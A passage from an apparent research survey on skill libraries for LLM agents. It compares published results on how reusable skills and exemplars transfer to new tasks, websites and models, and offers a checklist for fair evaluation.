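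Adding SkillGen's skills to other prompts gave more consistent results. Ding and colleagues added them to prompts with no examples, with one fixed demonstration and with one demonstration retrieved by Synapse, for each model in each environment. The success rate rose in 26 of the 27 cases, though in two by only 0.1 percentage points. In the other case, Qwen-Turbo with a retrieved demonstration in BabyAI, it fell from 45.5% to 42.8%.

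### A short segment or a whole demonstration?

Ding and colleagues also compared prompts that contained only SkillGen's golden segment, its cleaned-up best attempt, with prompts that contained whole demonstrations. The segment beat one retrieved demonstration in eight of nine cases. Against three retrieved demonstrations, which take up far more space, it won six, tied one and lost two.

In ALFWorld with Qwen2.5-7B, the golden segment scored 50.7%, against 17.1% for one retrieved demonstration and 19.4% for three. In BabyAI with Qwen-Turbo, one retrieved demonstration scored higher than the segment, 45.5% against 41.9%. The paper's comparison for ScienceWorld gives the golden segment the same scores as the complete method, apparently by mistake, so the counts above use the scores from another of its tables.

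These results favour short, clean examples, but they aren't quite evidence for cutting demonstrations into skills, because the golden segment is still an attempt at a whole task. It differs from Synapse's demonstrations mainly in how the program chose it and in having no invalid steps, so a builder who keeps whole demonstrations should at least remove the invalid steps.

Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026), in *Break It Down, Pass It On*, made the more direct comparison. Eleven models worked through streams of tasks in AppWorld, OfficeBench (office documents and email) and KramaBench (data analysis). One agent wrote a skill after each whole task. The other used a planner to divide each task and wrote a skill after each subtask. Both followed the same instructions for writing skills and retrieved five skills at a time. Feng and colleagues also ran each agent without skills for comparison, and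 tried storing the skills as text and as code.

| Average success rate (%) | No skills | Text skills | Code skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills from whole tasks, all models and benchmarks | 22.1 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| Skills from subtasks, all models and benchmarks | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.3 |
| Skills from whole tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro in AppWorld | 68.1 | 58.0 | 52.3 |
| Skills from subtasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro in AppWorld | 68.3 | 72.4 | 77.5 |

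Skills from whole tasks made the agents worse on average, while skills from subtasks made them better. The agent that worked on whole tasks also did better with skills from subtasks than with its own, so the skills explain at least part of the difference. The result held when Feng and colleagues changed the writing instructions and the order of the tasks.

The average gain is small, however. Text skills from subtasks added 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points gained by dividing the task into subtasks. Results also varied by model. Text skills from whole tasks raised Qwen3-235B's AppWorld score from 7.4% to 18.0%, while code skills from whole tasks lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 27.3% to 1.0%.

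The streams mix new instances with new combinations. AppWorld's tasks come in groups, typically of three, that share a workflow but differ in details such as names and amounts. A skill from a whole task should suit the other tasks in its group well, yet such skills lowered the average even on AppWorld.

### Estimating a skill's usefulness before a test

Feng and colleagues also propose a score that needs only the text of a skill and a list of task descriptions. Let cⱼ be the similarity between the embeddings of the skill and of task j, for N tasks. The score multiplies two quantities:

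specificity = P(the largest cⱼ ≥ the similarity of two random tasks)

abstractness = exp(H(softmax(c / 0.1))) / N

Specificity is close to 1 when the skill closely matches at least one task, and close to 0 when it resembles none. For abstractness, the softmax turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1, and the entropy H measures how evenly those shares are spread. Abstractness is 1 if the skill is equally similar to every task. With four tasks, a skill with similarities of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has an abstractness of 0.28, and one with 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 has 0.47.

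Success rates rose with this score. The agent that worked on whole tasks succeeded on 14.0% of tasks when it retrieved the lowest-scoring skills and 24.5% when it retrieved the highest-scoring ones. For the agent that worked on subtasks, the rate rose from 22.8% to 31.0%. This pattern might arise because better skills are retrieved for easier tasks, so Feng and colleagues also split each library at its median score and gave the agent one half at a time. The agent did better with the higher-scoring half.

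A builder could use the score to find skills that are too narrow or too vague. The builder should compute it from descriptions of development tasks, because choosing skills by their similarity to the test tasks would make those tasks less new.

### Holding out whole applications

A few recent studies keep something larger than individual tasks out of the training set, such as whole apps. *Learning and Reusing Policy Decompositions for Hierarchical Generalized Planning with LLM Agents* (Sohrabi, Ananthakrishnan et al., 2026) built a library of 159 skills from 30 groups of AppWorld tasks. For each group, a model wrote one program to solve every task in the group, then extracted reusable functions from it. Part of the test used two apps, Gmail and Amazon, that were absent from training.

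Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system solved 97.8% of the 139 task groups in this harder test with a library and 82.0% without one. The gap was much smaller on the normal test, where the apps were familiar (98.2% with the library and 96.4% without). For the weaker GPT-OSS-120B, the library raised the score from 0.7% to 41.0% on the harder test and from 0% to 62.5% on the normal one.

Some skills did carry over to the new apps. Separate functions for logging in to a phone app and to the payment service Venmo had become one function for logging in to any app, and it also worked for Gmail and Amazon. The tasks in those apps still needed other skills that the library lacked.

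But the library kept growing during the test. On the harder set, the programs used an average of 6.4 skills learned during the test and 1.5 that came unchanged from training. The system also ran each program, received the result and error messages from AppWorld's checker, and tried again. The agent without a library got the same feedback, so the comparison shows that learning and reusing skills helps, but not how much the training library contributed alone. To measure that, Sohrabi and colleagues would have needed one test with the library frozen and another that started from an empty library.

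*Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026) describes an agent that operates phone apps using a skill library built from 87 tasks. On 30 other tasks, the agent solved ten more than a version with no skills and three attempts per task. Five of the ten came from the 16 tasks for which it found an existing skill, where it solved 12 instead of 7. The other five came from tasks for which it found no skill and wrote a new one on the spot, so half the gain did not come from transfer.

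*ASPIRE* (2026) has a cleaner design. It stores repairs that fixed a robot's control programs on short tasks, then tests them on longer tasks kept out of the library. The robot gets one program for each long task, with no debugging or further learning, so this is close to a pure test of combining stored repairs in new ways. Success on the long tasks rose as the library was built from 0, 25, 50 and 90 short tasks. With all 90, the robot succeeded in 23% of attempts when objects had moved and 38% when the task had changed. These rates are low, but higher than those of the rival systems.

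Transfer remains hardest when the library lacks a skill that the new task needs. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for models that learned through further training instead of prompts. The models practised building a search tree for single numbers, then had to build one for points in two dimensions, which needs an extra operation. The practice helped only a little, and much less than training directly on the new task. A prompted agent can sometimes find the missing operation by trial and error, but that ability comes from the model and the environment's feedback, not from the library.

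### A checklist for a fair test

- Sort the test tasks into new instances, new combinations and missing skills, and report a score for each. ALFWorld allows all three. *What to Practice Next?* (2026) counts 24 games of placing one object in the standard test set, 31 of cleaning, 23 of heating, 21 of cooling, 18 of examining something under a lamp and 17 of placing two objects. If the library comes from placing one object, cleaning and heating, then placing two objects is a new combination, while cooling and using the lamp are missing skills.
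- Keep related tasks on the same side of the split. Tasks that share a template, a workflow or a room should all go into the library or all go into the test.
- Write and adjust the prompts on a separate set of development tasks. Instructions tuned on the test tasks can carry information about them even when the exemplars don't.
- Freeze the library before the test and allow one attempt per task, as *What to Practice Next?* does. If the finished system will go on learning, test that separately, and include a version that starts with an empty library.
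- Compare the library with several alternatives. *Generative Skill Composition for LLM Agents* (2026) tests an agent with no skills, with the whole library in its prompt, with retrieved skills and with skills chosen by hand for each task. Add one more, the source demonstrations in full, to find out whether cutting them up was worth the trouble.
- Give every method exemplars from the same source tasks, and the same number of them or the same number of tokens.
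- Use the same model and the same limit on actions throughout. Published ALFWorld scores are hard to compare because the limits differ: 20 steps for Ding and colleagues, 30 in *SkillAligner* (2026) and 50 in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*.
- Measure completed tasks, not successful calls to skills. In *SkillCraft* (2026), skills moved between easier and harder versions of a task typically ran without errors 97% to 100% of the time, but a skill can run perfectly and still be the wrong one.
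- Count the tasks that the library gained and those it lost, as *SkillAligner* does. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, found that skills written by models help on average across five domains but do harm in a significant number of cases. If an agent goes from 60 solved games to 67, it may have gained seven and lost none, which is unlikely to be chance, or gained 30 and lost 23, which could easily be.
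- Report the uncertainty. At a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points for 134 games and 24 points for the 17 games of placing two objects. Repeat the test with different source tasks and in a different order, because a library built from another set of demonstrations may perform quite differently.

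## Transfer to new websites, new models and large shared libraries

The tests in the previous section mostly changed the task and kept the same environment and model. Builders may also want to use a library on a new website, give it to a different model, or fill it with skills that other people have written. These changes are harder because a skill's steps may name buttons that the new site doesn't have, a different model may follow the same instructions badly, and the right skill is more difficult to pick from thousands than from six.

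### One airline's demonstration on three airline sites

Sodhi and colleagues ran HeaP ten times on each of three live airline websites. The demonstration in its prompts came from only one of the sites, and they report that the agent also worked on the other two.

HeaP's airline exemplars show how to type a city and then pick it from the suggestions, a routine that isn't specific to JetBlue. The planner can also adapt its plan to a page with different input boxes.

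The test was small, and the sites were very similar. If an agent succeeds in seven of ten runs, the 95% interval for its true success rate is about 40% to 89%. Airline search forms have much the same fields, usually for two cities and two dates. The JetBlue demonstrator typed the dates, so a site that accepts only clicks on a calendar would need an exemplar that isn't in this recording.

### A shared purpose with separate steps for each site

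Skills that contain more detail about one site usually carry over less well to other sites. In *PolySkill*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested two systems that store web skills as programs, Agent Skill Induction and SkillWeaver, on websites that their libraries didn't cover. Skill reuse was below 9% for Agent Skill Induction and below 3% for SkillWeaver.

One way to reuse skills across websites comes from software engineering, where programmers often separate what a function does from how it does it. The model first writes a template for a type of site, such as online shops. The template lists functions that any shop should have, such as searching for an item and adding it to the cart, but not the clicks that carry them out. The model then writes a version of each function for each shop. A longer skill, such as buying an item, calls these functions by name, so the same skill works on every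 shop that has them.

When the agent visits a new shop, the template gives it a list of functions to write. After the agent's first successful search, the model writes that shop's search function, and the system checks it by rerunning the task, as in Agent Skill Induction. The purpose of each skill and the longer procedures therefore carry over to the new site, but the agent still has to learn which clicks perform each skill there.

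Yu and colleagues also let GPT-4.1 explore shopping sites without assigned tasks and save skills from its successes. The table gives its success rates in percent and, in brackets, a measure of how much it used the saved skills.

| Site explored beforehand | WebArena's shop | Amazon | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 47.3 | 60.5 |
| WebArena's shop | 42.3 (14.9) | 50.2 (3.3) | 61.2 (2.8) |
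| Amazon | 38.1 (2.7) | 69.5 (48.3) | 61.5 (3.0) |
| Target | 38.0 (2.1) | 48.5 (3.5) | 77.0 (52.1) |
| All three, in an order the agent chose | 43.1 (14.6) | 66.7 (36.4) | 75.2 (19.4) |

Exploring one site raised the agent's success rate on that site by 5 to 22 points, but on the other two by only 0.6 to 2.9 points. The agent hardly used its skills on sites it hadn't explored. Exploring all three sites gave good results on each, but this doesn't test transfer to a new site.

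On Mind2Web's real websites, Yu and colleagues let both PolySkill and Agent Skill Induction keep adding skills during the test. With GPT-4.1, PolySkill solved about 63% of new tasks, against 59% for Agent Skill Induction, and 63% to 64% of tasks on new types of site, against 62%. The gaps were wider with the open model Qwen3-Coder, at 47.5% against 41.5% on new tasks and 39.9% against 35.2% on new types of site. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge which attempts had succeeded, and its judgments matched people's 85% of the time, so a gap of one or two points means little.

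The figures for reuse on new websites are also unclear. The PolySkill paper's introduction gives 31% for its method and less than 18% for earlier methods, while its conclusion gives 73% and less than 31%.

The template's benefit is easier to see when an agent learns one site after another. In one experiment, the agent built its library on WebArena's shop, then continued learning on Amazon and Target. Agent Skill Induction got worse on the original shop, while PolySkill's performance there stayed stable and ended 4.9 points ahead.

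The method works best for common types of site. A site that mixes shopping with social networking may not fit any template, and faults in the first template carry over to every site that uses it. Yu and colleagues stored programs, but a library of exemplars could be divided the same way, with the builder writing each skill's subgoal, arguments and completion test once and filing the exemplars by site.

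### Recombining the parts of existing skills

*SkillPyramid* takes skills apart so that a model can recombine the parts when no existing skill fits the task. A model first groups related skills. If several of them share an operation, it writes that operation as a small skill and has the originals refer to it. In a household library, for example, the skills for heating, cooling and cleaning could all refer to a single skill for finding an object. If several skills follow the same pattern, the model writes a general outline, such as "change the object, then put it away".

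For a new task, the model writes a skill, taking its structure from the outlines and its details from the small skills. If the agent succeeds with this skill, the system adds it to the library.

Across four models, this method averaged 84.8 points on unseen ALFWorld and ScienceWorld tasks, which are new instances of familiar types. The average was 73.9 for agents with the same initial skills in a flat list and 58.1 for agents with no skills. Tests on the "seen" tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2 removed parts of the method to find which ones produced the gain.

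| Version | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 66.4 | 69.9 |
| Flat list of skills | 75.7 | 71.6 |
| Recombines skills but doesn't save new ones | 76.4 | 73.7 |
| Writes new skills from scratch | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| Full method | 81.4 | 76.3 |

Most of the method's gain over the flat list in ALFWorld came from skills it saved during the test, and the agent with a flat list couldn't save any. Without saving new skills, the method beat the flat list by only 0.7 points, or one game out of 140. But new skills helped only when the model built them from existing ones. With skills the model wrote from scratch, the agent did slightly worse in ALFWorld than with no skills.

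The general outlines need the most checking. In a manual check of samples from the ALFWorld library, 20% of the outlines were wrong, compared with 10% of the small skills, though each sample had only 20 entries. The system can't remove a faulty skill once it is in the library. Outlines also help less when success depends on details. In WebShop, where the agent must buy a product with exactly the right size, colour or price, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 32.0 with the method and 31.6 without skills.

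### One model builds the library and others use it

A strong model can collect the trajectories and write the skills for cheaper models to use. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillX*, had the open model GLM-4.6 attempt each training task four times and write skills at three levels:

- Planning skills list the steps of a whole task in order, without the detours in the recording.
- Functional skills give the tool calls for one subtask. They are the closest to skills cut from demonstrations.
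- Atomic skills are notes on a single tool, with typical settings and common mistakes.

The model then merged near-duplicates, and the system rejected skills that named nonexistent tools or settings. To widen the library, GLM-4.6 also practised with tools it had never used or had often misused, and wrote skills from those attempts.

When an agent receives a new task, the system fetches the plans of similar tasks, and the agent's model rewrites them as a draft plan. The system then uses each step of the draft to search for functional and atomic skills, and the model discards those that don't apply. The system leaves the draft out of the agent's prompt because it may contain guesses.

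The tests used new tasks from three environments. BFCL-v3 tests tool use over several turns, and in τ²-Bench the agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. The table gives average success rates in percent, without and with the library.

| Agent's model | AppWorld | BFCL-v3 | τ²-Bench, shop | τ²-Bench, airline | τ²-Bench, telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 27.7 → 35.1 | 53.7 → 63.7 | 53.8 → 66.9 | 38.8 → 47.5 | 36.3 → 43.8 |
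| Kimi K2 | 46.9 → 56.4 | 65.2 → 66.8 | 75.6 → 78.1 | 51.3 → 58.8 | 78.1 → 82.5 |
| GLM-4.6 | 60.3 → 64.9 | 76.7 → 79.5 | 76.3 → 82.5 | 70.0 → 76.3 | 70.6 → 71.9 |

The library helped in all fifteen cases. Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the three models when used without skills, gained 9.4 points on average, compared with 5.1 for Kimi K2 and 4.2 for GLM-4.6, which had written the skills.

On AppWorld, the best rival method for reusing experience was less than a point behind for Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.6, and 3.4 points behind for Kimi K2. *SkillPyramid* separately compared methods on ALFWorld's unseen games, where DeepSeek-V3.2 won 79.9% with SkillX and 80.6% with a plain list of skills.

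The test may also be flawed. Wang and colleagues write that they stop refining the library when performance on the test distribution stops improving. If they used the test tasks themselves to decide when to stop, the scores are somewhat too high. For GLM-4.6 on AppWorld without the extra practice, one, two and three rounds of refinement gave 62.4%, 64.3% and 61.5%, so the choice of when to stop can change the result by about three points.

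The best combination of skill levels varied by model. On AppWorld, Qwen3-32B did best with planning skills alone, because it tended to copy the more detailed skills instead of adapting them. Kimi K2 did best with functional and atomic skills, and GLM-4.6 with all three levels. A builder can therefore keep one library, but should test which levels to give each model.

A model doesn't always do better with skills it wrote itself than with another model's. On BFCL-v3, GPT-4.1 solved 49.7% of tasks without skills, 50.7% with its own and 60.0% with GLM-4.6's. On AppWorld, it scored 68.6% with its own skills and 66.8% with GLM-4.6's.

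All these agents used the same tools as GLM-4.6. The skills refer to particular tools and settings, which Wang and colleagues say makes them harder to reuse with very different tools.

### Large libraries of written instructions

The largest shared libraries mostly hold written instructions, often in the Agent Skills format, rather than exemplars cut from demonstrations. Results from them are therefore only indirect evidence about exemplar libraries. They are most useful for understanding how to find and choose skills, which becomes a problem in any large library.

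*SkillsBench* (2026) tests the best case, in which people have written skills for the tasks in the benchmark. It has 86 tasks in 11 fields, and its results come from 7,308 attempts by seven combinations of agent and model. The skills raised the average success rate by 16.2 percentage points, but the gain ranged from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare. On 16 of 84 tasks, the agents did worse with the skills. Skills that the models wrote for themselves didn't help on average.

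In some of these tasks, the skills nearly give away the solution. One task is to find the days on which rivers flooded at certain measuring stations. Its three skills explain how to download the water levels, give the web address of the flood thresholds, and include code for counting the days.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, made the conditions more realistic in stages. They collected 34,198 skills from public code repositories and had three models attempt 84 of the *SkillsBench* tasks, three times each. The table gives success rates in percent.

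| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| The task's own skills, which the agent may load or ignore | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Five skills that the agent finds in the collection, which includes the task's own | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Five skills that the agent finds in the collection, without the task's own | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
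| None | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

With the task's own skills removed, Claude Opus 4.6 scored only three points higher than with no skills, a difference that could be chance with 252 attempts. The other two models did slightly worse than with no skills. Liu and colleagues suggest that weaker models waste effort on irrelevant skills, while stronger ones can ignore them.

Claude had trouble choosing skills even from a short list. When only the task's own skills were available, it loaded all of them in 49% of attempts. With irrelevant skills added to bring the list to five, that share fell to 31%, and the success rate fell from 51.2% to 43.5%.

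Searching the collection caused further losses. A search that compared the task description with skill names and descriptions put 47% of the right skills among its first five results. When Claude could try several queries, combine keyword search with embeddings and search the full text of the skills, the share rose to 65.5%. Keyword search alone found 26.6%.

Liu and colleagues then had the agent rewrite the skills it had found. It read them, tried the task, judged its own attempt without seeing the official check, and combined the useful parts into new skills for a second attempt. When the collection included the task's own skills, this raised Claude's success rate from 40.1% to 48.2% and Qwen's from 26.7% to 30.8%, but lowered Kimi's from 33.5% to 26.7%. When the collection lacked those skills, the changes ranged from a loss of half a point to a gain of 3.3 points. Rewriting can combine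 useful material from several skills, but only if the collection contains some. Liu and colleagues did not test agents that practised without skills, so part of the gain may come from the practice attempt.

### Why written skills help, and what happens as the library grows

*Demystifying Agent Skills*, by researchers at Princeton, UC San Diego and other universities, compares two ways of reusing the same past attempts. One agent received cleaned-up records of the attempts, much like whole demonstrations, another received a single written skill that a model had distilled from them, and a third received neither.

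In 528 matched comparisons, the agents succeeded 55.9% of the time with the records, 61.9% with the skill and 59.1% with neither. The skill's lead was 6.1 points over the records (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.4) and 2.8 points over using neither (−2.3 to 8.0). The smaller lead could be due to chance.

That average combines skills drawn from successful and failed attempts. Skills from five successful attempts raised the success rate in all six combinations of model and benchmark, by 11 to 29 points, while skills from five failed attempts lowered it in all six. But the agents were repeating the tasks that the attempts came from, so these figures don't measure transfer to new tasks.

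A model also classified how the skill had affected each run. The skill gave the agent a procedure to follow, such as an order of steps or a list of checks, in 65.7% of cases, and supplied facts the agent lacked in only 4.5%. People checked the categories of success and failure but not these classifications, so these two percentages are approximate. Failures in setting up the software environment fell from 5.3% of runs without skills to 0.2% with them.

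Agents misapplied or ignored the written skill in 10% of the runs that included one. With recorded attempts instead of skills, 10.6% of runs ran out of time, compared with 4.4% with skills, because the records included long explorations and failed branches. Short exemplars cut from clean demonstrations might avoid much of this problem, but the study didn't test them.

The researchers also increased the number of available skills from 5 to 100, always including the right ones. Embedding search ranked a right skill first 88.3% of the time with 5 skills and 76.9% with 100. When the other skills were similar to the right ones, the figures were 70.5% and 53.4%, so similarity reduced accuracy more than the increase in the number of skills did.

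When the agents worked on the tasks with the whole set available, the share of the skills they used that were correct fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. Their success rate stayed about the same, at 36.4% with 5 skills and 39.3% with 100. Some of the "wrong" skills may have been related closely enough to help.

In *More Skills, Worse Agents*, Song and Wei (2026) found that performance did fall as the library grew. They separated the effect of choosing the wrong skill from that of having more text in the context. Wrong choices explained a significant part of the fall and reduced performance more as the library grew, while the effect of the extra text was indistinguishable from zero. The two studies agree that choosing gets harder. A wrong choice probably reduces performance more on tasks that the agent can't solve without the right skill.

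*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* found that a skill can match a task's topic without supporting the operations the task requires, and that ranking the relevant skills by those operations led to better choices. When a task required several skills, agents did better with a plan that gave each stage an objective, or with a map of which results each step depended on, than with a simple sequence. Skills with explicit subgoals and starting conditions already contain much of this information.

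### Do the strongest models still gain?

In Sodhi and colleagues' 2023 trial, GPT-4 still gained from HeaP on the longer tasks. In the 2026 results, strong models also gained from skills, but usually less than weak ones did.

| Model and test | No skills | Skills | Skills rewritten for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 57.7 | 61.4 | 65.5 |
| Kimi K2.5, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.6 | 50.6 | 56.2 |
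| Qwen3.5-397B, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 44.7 | 44.2 | 49.1 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, ALFWorld, unseen games | 88.1 | not tested | 91.8 |

The first three rows come from Liu and colleagues. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks and no skills written for them, so the agents searched the public collection. Claude gained 3.7 points from the skills it found and another 4.1 after rewriting them.

In the last row, from *SkillPyramid*, GPT-5.5 won only five more of the 134 games with the skill library. It had lost just 16 without skills, however, so the library removed almost a third of its failures. The library also cut the average number of steps from 14.5 to 12.3. A strong agent on an easy benchmark may therefore save more effort than the gain in its success rate suggests.

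Some strong models have gained much more, as GPT-5 did with WebXSkill and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with a growing library on AppWorld's unfamiliar apps. On *SkillsBench*, skills helped a little in software engineering and a lot in healthcare, which suggests that gains depend on what the model already knows how to do. If so, a library is most useful for procedures that a strong model couldn't guess, such as an organisation's own rules. Newer models are already in use, and a builder should retest old skills whenever the model changes.

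### Training a model until it no longer needs the skills

Developers who can train a model can use skills only as a training aid. In *SKILL0*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) started reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, with a full set of skills in the prompt, then removed them in stages. In ALFWorld, the model could use up to six skill files in the first stage, three in the second and none in the last. Every ten training steps, a program tested the model on matching tasks with and without each file, and kept only the files that still helped.

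The models were small versions of Qwen2.5-VL, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Before training, adding the skills to the 3-billion version's prompt raised the share of ALFWorld games it solved from 15.2% to 29.3%. After training, it solved 87.9% with no skills in the prompt and 86.3% with them. A similar training method that never used skills reached 78.2%.

Taking the skills away during training was essential, because a model trained with them throughout comes to depend on its prompt. When Lu and colleagues kept all six skill files available until the end of training, the success rate dropped by 12 to 13 points when they removed the skills from the prompt.

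Training did not always beat keeping skills in the prompt. In ALFWorld, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 89.8%, about the same as the 89.9% for SkillRL, a method that trains the model and also keeps skills in its prompt. On questions that required a search engine, it scored 44.4%, below SkillRL's 47.1%.

The method also takes a lot of computation to set up. Training in ALFWorld takes up to 23,040 attempts (16 tasks per step, eight attempts per task and up to 180 steps), not counting the tests of each skill file. SKILL0's skills are stored in one model's weights, so a developer who switches to another model has to train again. SkillX's library, by contrast, worked with other models without any training.
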